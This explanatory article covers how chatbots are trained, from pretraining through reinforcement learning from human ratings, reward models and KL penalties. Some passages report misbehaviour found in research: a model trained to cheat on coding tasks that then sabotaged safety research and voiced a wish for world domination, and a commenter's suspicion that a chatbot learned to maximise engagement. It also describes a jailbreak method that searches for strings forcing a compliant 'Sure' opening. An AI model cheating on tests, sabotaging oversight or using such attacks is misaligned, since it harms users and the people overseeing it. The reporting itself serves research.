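# Training reasoning models on human ratings, and how it shapes chatbot behaviour

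## How a language model is trained, in the terms this account needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Developers train these models in two phases. The first phase uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and produces a model that writes fluently and contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions. The second phase uses examples of good answers and scores for the model's own answers. Much of what users notice about a chatbot, such as the length of its answers or whether it will contradict them, comes from this second phase, so it matters who or what gives the scores. Until 2024, the scores came mostly from people or from models trained to predict what people would like. Since then, a growing share has come from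 programs that check answers and language models that grade them.

### Tokens and sampling

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Capitals and spaces can change how a word is tokenised, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens.

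The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. A surrounding program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the response ends. The program can take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. More often it samples, drawing the next token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Sampling therefore gives many different responses to one prompt. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, each competition maths problem 16 times, and the 16 responses began in 15.6 different ways on average. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety because it works by choosing among samples.

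### From pretraining to an assistant

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token of a document, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a base model.

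A base model continues documents. Lambert, who has helped to build several open chatbots, shows this with the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named the right president, but the further training changed what the model wrote after his name.

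Post-training is everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example responses to prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token, much as it trained on web pages. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and receives scores for them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that became the template for later chatbots, went through this sequence once. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models go through many rounds by 2026.

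### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical score. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible response a probability. The reward is the score a response receives.

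Suppose a model samples two responses to a prompt from Lambert's lecture, which asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater prefers the scattering answer, so it gets a reward of 1 and the vague answer gets 0. The training program subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward, which leaves +0.5 for the scattering answer and −0.5 for the vague one. It then changes the weights slightly to make the scattering answer more likely on this prompt and the vague answer less likely. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so clear explanations of other things tend to become more likely too.

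Real runs use more responses per prompt, many prompts per step, and hundreds or thousands of steps. Each step samples responses from the policy produced by the previous step.

In symbols, for a prompt x and a response y, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the direction in which the weights move as

(R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the reward and b is a baseline, which in the example is the average reward, 0.5. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. A reward above the baseline moves the weights in that direction, and a reward below it moves them in the opposite direction. Later algorithms refine this formula, including GRPO, which many developers of reasoning models use. Training methods that use human ratings usually add a KL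 penalty, which penalizes moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

### Reinforcement needs something to reinforce

The y in the formula is a response that the policy has just sampled. If both answers about the sky had been equally vague, the procedure would not have supplied the idea of scattering. Their rewards would also have been equal, so the difference from the average would have been zero and the reward would not have changed the weights. Nearly the same problem arises when successes are rare. If a good response turns up once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 has less than a 2% chance of containing one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) deals with problems on which every attempt fails by adding teacher guidance on a few of them until some attempts succeed and the rewards differ again.

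In one test, reinforcement learning improved a model almost entirely by making it more reliable at things it could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Sampled 64 times on each problem, the earlier version solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. However, this was a small model already specialised in maths, and the problems were easy.

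The evidence is less clear on harder problems. On 120 competition problems, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 40% of them and the base model 30%, though 16 attempts are too few to show which problems the base model could never solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) counted the problems that a trillion-parameter model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. That number rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

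The early rise is possible because the policy changes during training. A rare response becomes common, and variations on it that were once too improbable to turn up begin to appear among the samples. Researchers still argue about how far this can go. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the effect depends on the base model's competence. Reinforcement learning sharpens the choice among responses where the base model already succeeds, and it may bring out new behaviour near the limit of that competence.

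The limit hardly matters for writing style, unlike for hard mathematics. Compliments, caveats, apologies and headings all occur in ordinary text, so a model will sometimes produce them without any encouragement, and a reward that favours them will have many examples to reinforce.

### Credit goes to the whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, with one term for each token:

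log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The factor R − b multiplies the entire sum, so every token gets the same credit or blame. If the scattering answer had opened with "Great question!", the update would have made that compliment more likely too, even though the rater chose the answer for its physics.

Several research groups have tried to fix this. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, argues that uniform credit ignores which steps led to success or failure. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, notes that generic templates, formatting phrases and unsupported explanations can get credit because they appear in a rewarded response. Errors can get credit in the same way. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026),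 a model writes a database query that reads a table called "telephone", which does not exist. When developers combine several rewards, the penalty for such an error is spread over the whole response, and credit for the response's other qualities can outweigh it.

Averaging over many prompts limits this problem. If "Great question!" appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. The phrase becomes more common when it tends to appear in the same responses as whatever is being rewarded, even if it contributes nothing itself. In a short training run, chance can have the same effect.

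It is hard to tell from a model's responses alone which habits improve its answers and which were reinforced only because they appeared alongside useful ones. After reinforcement learning, the model that Zhang and colleagues studied began its 16 responses in only 3.2 different ways on average, usually with "Alright, I have this problem". Even this seemingly empty opening helped. When the researchers forced the base model to start with "Alright" and write the rest unaided, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the total gain from reinforcement learning.

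Some methods give credit more finely. VinePPO, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes, restarts from points partway through a response and samples several continuations from each to estimate how the chance of success changed along the way. The extra samples take a lot of computation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes giving credit as an active area of research.

### Reasoning models

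A reasoning model is trained to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then gave strained interpretations of each line to make it fit. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

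Developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Users see little of this reasoning because the reasoning tokens do not appear in the answer, although OpenAI bills customers for them.

The reinforcement step treats a chain of thought as part of the response. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens before reinforcement learning to 6,504 after it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a few tokens determine the reward, but thousands of others also receive credit for it.

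### Who or what gives the reward

People can provide the reward by comparing or rating responses. Nobody can rate every response in a long training run, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on code the model wrote. This is called a verifiable reward. A third source is a model judge, a language model that reads the response and grades it, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

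Developers mix these sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, still lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. But Lambert notes that AI now provides much of the feedback that once came from people.

The two answers about the sky show why the source of reward matters. A rater who knows some physics will pick the scattering answer, while a rater in a hurry may pick whichever sounds friendlier. A program that checks only whether the response is a single sentence passes both, so training favours neither. A model judge will score the scattering answer higher if its rubric calls for a mechanism, and may score the vague one higher if the rubric calls for everyday language. The model, prompt and samples are the same in every case, but the weights change differently. Chatbot developers have changed the source of reward several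 times, and each change raises the question of which behaviours will become more common.

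## Up to 2021: why models trained only on internet text gave erratic answers

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a base model whose largest version had 175 billion weights. By 2021 hundreds of organisations were using it, according to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). If given the same factual question several times, GPT-3 might write a good answer, a joke, a common myth or three more questions. It had been trained only to predict text, with no reward for being right or useful, and this made its answers erratic in several ways.

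### A question is the start of a document

A base model continues whatever text it gets, and on the internet a question isn't always followed immediately by its answer. After "What is the capital of France?", a travel page may well continue with "The capital of France is Paris." A geography quiz is more likely to continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and put the answers at the bottom of the page. Both continuations are good predictions, and pretraining doesn't favour the answer just because the user wanted one.

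Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a stranger example in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long post from Anthropic. They entered the line "Please write me a poem about cats" into Claude Opus 4.6 without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model closed a quotation mark and then wrote several lines of settings like those at the end of a Jupyter notebook (a file that mixes code with text), where they would be a sensible continuation. Claude Opus 4.6 isn't a base model, but Marks and colleagues find that its continuations look very similar to a base model's when the conversation format is missing.

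### A question doesn't show who is answering

Pretraining text comes from doctors, novelists, pranksters and people who are confidently wrong. To predict how a document continues, the model has to imitate whoever seems to be writing it, and a short question gives few clues about who that is. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. It named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then wrote that it was kidding and changed the answer to the Atlantic salmon. It also wrote that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, which is a myth.

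Popularity is a poor guide to which of these voices a model should imitate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, looked for good answers on Reddit and found that witty or sarcastic comments often got more votes than serious, informative ones.

### Each sample is a new draw

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty combines with sampling. Suppose the text "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" could come from four kinds of document. The model gives 40% to a reference page with the correct answer, 30% to a forum post that repeats the arthritis myth, 20% to a list of questions without answers, and 10% to a thread of jokes. The probability of a continuation y after the prompt x is then a weighted sum over the kinds of document d:

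P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

A real model has no labelled list of document types, but its probabilities behave roughly as if they came from such a mixture. Ten samples might look like this:

| Sample | Kind of document | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum post | You'll get arthritis. |
| 2 | Reference page | Nothing in particular happens. |
| 3 | List of questions | What happens if you swallow chewing gum? |
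| 4 | Forum post | You'll wear out the joints. |
| 5 | Reference page | Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis. |
| 6 | Jokes | People stop sitting next to you at the cinema. |
| 7 | Reference page | The habit is harmless. |
| 8 | Forum post | You'll end up with hands like my aunt's. |
| 9 | Forum post | Arthritis, according to my doctor. |
| 10 | List of questions | What happens if you never cut your nails? |

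The correct answer is the most likely kind of continuation, but this batch contains more myths than correct answers. That isn't unusual. Only about 3.5% of batches would match the percentages exactly, with four correct answers, three myths, two further questions and one joke. Two people who each ask once get the same kind of continuation only 30% of the time.

Greedy decoding would give everyone the same answer, though it might be the wrong one. Suppose the reference pages divide their 40% evenly among four opening words, while five out of six forum posts begin with "You'll". Then "You'll" has a probability of 25% and each of the reference pages' openings has 10%. Greedy decoding picks "You'll" and goes on to the myth. (Training on human ratings later reduced the variety among samples, which is a separate matter from making them correct.)

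### An early slip becomes part of the text

The program that runs the model doesn't normally go back to replace a token, so the model continues from its own mistakes just as it would from the user's words. Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the program happens to sample "Yes" as the first token. In documents where the answer starts with "Yes", the text that follows mostly supports it, so a likely continuation is "Yes, 91 is prime because no smaller number divides it evenly." But 91 is 7 times 13, and the same model might have written that if the answer had started with "No". Longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

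Researchers can produce this effect on purpose by writing the opening of a response themselves. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", which the model completed with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about AI takeover. They explain some attacks on chatbots the same way. The attacker searches for a string of characters that makes the response open with "Sure", and a response that starts by complying will probably continue to comply.

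Both examples involve chatbots, so post-training hasn't removed the tendency. But chatbots do sometimes correct themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then said the sum was correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues point out that people on the internet rarely reverse themselves like this over a simple fact. A base model therefore has few such corrections to imitate.

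### How examples in the prompt steadied base models

Before post-training became common, users could make a base model more reliable with few-shot prompting. They put several worked examples before the new question, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. The examples work because they are likely in some kinds of document and very unlikely in others, which narrows down the kind of text the model should produce next.

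Suppose the knuckle question comes after three ordinary trivia questions, each with a plain, correct answer. Suppose also that each trivia question would get such an answer 90% of the time on a reference page, 50% in a forum, 10% in a thread of jokes and 5% in a list of questions. We can multiply the original probability of each kind of text by the chance of three such answers in a row, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The reference page then has a probability of 89% and the forum 11%, while the joke thread and the list of unanswered questions together have less than 0.1%.

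The arthritis myth still appears in about one in nine answers. Many people who answer trivia correctly also believe it, so putting correct trivia answers in the prompt does little to rule out writers who hold that belief. Few-shot prompts set the format of a response well but are much less effective at removing errors that otherwise sensible writers make.

Researchers at Anthropic used a longer prompt in 2021. According to Marks and colleagues, it contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, followed by the new user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the prompt made helpful replies the most likely continuation. Anthropic then used a method it called context distillation to train the model's weights so that it behaved as if a prompt of this kind were present.

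### Larger models repeated more falsehoods

Lin and colleagues' test, TruthfulQA, measured the errors that models still make when the prompt sets the format of their answers. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The usual prompt consisted of trivia questions unlike those in the test, and the models used greedy decoding, so wrong answers weren't due to unlucky sampling.

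The researchers counted an answer as true if it avoided stating anything false. "No comment" therefore counted as true, and they recorded separately whether an answer was informative. GPT-3 scored as follows, with B for billions of weights and M for millions:

| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, trivia prompt | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
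| 1.3B, trivia prompt | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B, trivia prompt | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175B, trivia prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175B, prompt encouraging truth | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175B, prompt encouraging falsehood | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a random sample of 250 questions. Larger versions of GPT-3 fell further below that score than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

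Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should produce more of them. Other mistakes should become rarer with size. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. It hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor would make fewer errors like that. (Researchers have since offered a statistical explanation of why models invent facts they haven't learned.)

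The smallest model scored higher partly because it often gave uninformative answers. Nearly 23% of its answers were true but uninformative, against about 2% for the largest model. The largest gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, but it also made more definite, false statements. The filtering was also biased against the largest model, since the researchers had removed questions it could answer. But on the 380 unfiltered questions, it still had a lower average truth score than the smallest (0.284 against 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1). Larger versions of GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that Lin and colleagues hadn't used for filtering, also did worse than smaller ones.

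To check whether the wording of the questions was to blame, they changed one to three words in each to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these, so learned misconceptions are the best explanation for most of the fall.

The prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised the largest model's truthfulness score from 20.4% to 58.1%. Most of the improvement came from noncommittal answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points.

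The finding that larger models are less truthful applies to models from 2019 to 2021. Lin and colleagues later added results for three newer families, in which truthfulness rose again with size among the largest models. DeepMind had filtered the pretraining text for its Gopher models more heavily towards high-quality, scientific sources, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human ratings, and Anthropic had used context distillation. Without the distillation, Anthropic's models became less truthful with size, as the older models had. A larger model repeats more falsehoods when its training text contains them and neither the training nor the prompt steers it away from them.

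### Does post-training mainly select a style?

If a base model can already write good answers but mixes them with other text, post-training might only need to pick out the good ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed this as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They suggested that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users.

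To test this, they trained a 65-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on just 1,000 prompts with responses, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and added 250 by hand. They wanted varied prompts but a consistent style of response, so they threw out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, for instance. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. The workers judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a Llama model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

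*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further by introducing URIAL, a method for turning a base model into an assistant without additional training. *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on searching scientific literature, quotes the 2023 paper's conclusion that the evidence strongly supports LIMA's hypothesis.

These results show that a base model needs very little help to answer like an assistant. They are weaker evidence that only its style changes. People's preferences depend partly on style, so preference tests overrate a model whose training examples were chosen for style. Even so, crowd workers preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's more often than not. LIMA was also less dependable when a request was harmful. Its training set included only 13 examples of such requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts. It did worst when the malicious intent was implicit.

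Lambert objects to calling post-training "just style transfer". He agrees that the base model limits how well the final model can perform, but thinks early post-training fell far short of that limit. He compares pretraining to building a car's chassis, and post-training to the hard work of getting the most performance out of it.

A stronger objection to the selection view is that training can teach a model to do things it almost never did before. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to train several models to reproduce a line from a film. When only the complete line earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned. These results support the selection view. But the researchers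 also tried rewarding text that was close to the line, and they report that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Each small improvement earns some reward, so the model doesn't have to produce the whole line by chance.

Other evidence is equally mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to gain a new ability by training on difficult chess puzzles. The evidence for the selection view is stronger for tone and format than for difficult skills.

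### The assistant as a character from pretraining

Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some understanding of the people in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this account, rewarding a response also makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it, so rewarding a habit that raters like could also strengthen other traits that tend to go with it.

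Some odd experimental results fit this well. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the argument, describes training Claude to cheat on programming tasks, after which it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence about someone's character. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and others (2025), who found a pattern of internal activity linked to behaving like an assistant. The base versions of the models already contained this pattern, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

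A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* complained that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. In the experiments under discussion, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in general. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so supporters would also have counted it as a success if the models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful. The commenter didn't accept this but admitted that a result involving bird names was harder to explain away. Predictions made before an experiment would test the theory better than later explanations.

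Post-training can also give a model preferences that affect what it writes for speakers other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the user would ask the model to solve a simple probability problem, and tails meant the user would ask for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

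Another commenter wondered whether the persona account could explain GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, since some of its unhealthy conversations with users may have had no precedent in the pretraining text. The commenter suspected that GPT-4o had learned to maximise engagement during post-training. Marks and colleagues similarly allow that a model trained for engagement might learn to switch between personas until one held the user's attention, even if no single persona had that aim. Anthropic leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona account explains, and whether it will still hold as post-training grows.

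### Chatbot text in recent pretraining data

GPT-3 learned from web pages and other text collected before ChatGPT existed. Recent pretraining data contain chatbot transcripts and worked solutions, so current base models have been trained on many examples of questions followed by helpful answers. Lambert adds that base models are becoming more flexible because of better data mixtures and because of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen text.

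According to Marks and colleagues, text about earlier chatbots seems to influence how new ones behave. They cite Tice and others (2026), who increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly. The post-trained assistant then behaved worse, and it behaved better when they added descriptions of good behaviour. Anthropic has midtrained models on stories about admirable AI systems.

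A base model from 2026 that answers a question straight away may be imitating earlier chatbots, including any habits that human ratings reinforced in them. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of what plain internet text can teach.

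## 2017 to 2022: training on human ratings, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every response, and no existing formula measured the quality of writing well. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked ROUGE against people's choices between two summaries of the same text. People chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. For summaries from the researchers' best models, the figure fell to about 50%.

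People can usually pick the better of two summaries even if they can't define what makes a summary good. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worked out how to train models on such choices, first with simulated robots and then with text.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip in terms of the robot's joints and speeds, but anyone can recognise a backflip. So a person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

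Three processes ran at the same time. The policy controlled the robot, a program sent pairs of clips of the robot's movements to the person, and a reward model learned from the person's choices to predict the reward that trained the policy. The reward model made the method affordable, because the person had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did. The researchers also tried the method on Atari games, where they estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

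Nobody could score the backflips independently, so Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the policy never learned to finish the first level from people's choices, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

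The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. OpenAI later found the same with text. When it asked for scores from 1 to 10, two good raters would use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. If people made them all at the start, the reward model learned only from the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Having people make new comparisons throughout training prevented this, because they could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

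### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two responses isn't yet a number for each. Christiano and colleagues got the numbers from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores:

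P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. In the earlier blue sky example, suppose the reward model gives the scattering answer (A) a score of 1.2 and the vague one (B) a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the scattering answer 73% of the time.

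Training then compares this prediction with what the rater did. The loss, which training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose the scattering answer, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose the vague one. The first choice pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27 (the probability the model gave to the other outcome), while the second pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. These pushes balance when 73% of raters choose the scattering answer, so the gap between the scores comes to reflect how often people prefer one response to the other.

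The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0.

With this formula, a single careless click can have a lot of influence. If one response leads by 10 points and a rater picks the other by mistake, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single choice can produce a loss of more than about 3.

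For text, the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, because scoring text depends on what a language model has already learned about language. Engineers replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number.

### Raters who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor to OpenAI's GPT-3. In two of the tasks, the model had to continue an extract from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and raters picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on about 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

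Summarizing news articles and Reddit posts was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each, and the model mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but they slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences to the model's summaries.

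Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on human summaries with supervised learning. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy, and the reward model learned from that shortcut.

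The raters also often disagreed. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same one 46% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 61% of the time. Random choices would match 25% of the time.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is only reliable for text like the text it was trained on. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues took the reward from a program that recognises positive product reviews and trained the policy on nothing else. It soon wrote strings of upbeat words with no grammar, including "easily easily easily", which got high scores. Their remedy was the KL penalty, and later developers adopted it. The policy maximises

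E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over responses sampled from the policy π. The second measures how far π has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

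This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for r and put the result into the objective. After some cancelling, the objective becomes

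β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives only the two answers about the sky, the scattering answer 20% of the time and the vague one 80%, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 as before. The best policy then depends on β:

| β | Scattering answer | Vague answer |
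|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

With β at 0.5, the unchanged policy earns an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty. Always giving the scattering answer raises the reward to 1.2 but incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the net score is still about 0.4. The policy that gives it 65% of the time scores 0.61 after the penalty. A response with a reference probability of zero keeps that probability, whatever its reward.

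Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it would require scoring every possible response. Reinforcement learning only moves the policy towards the solution, and after 2 million sampled continuations Ziegler and colleagues' policies were still well short of it. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty has two purposes. It discourages the policy from giving the same response every time, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model has seen. (Even so, a policy trained too hard on predicted ratings gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.)

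A bug at OpenAI showed how well the penalty can preserve fluent language. While rewriting some code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural English as it was trained towards the lowest ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

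### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often each rater agreed with the researchers. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the raters' work. Raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

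The researchers compared each model's summaries with those people had written for their own posts. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human ratings. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Training on ratings most improved how much of a post's important information the summaries covered. The models trained this way also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

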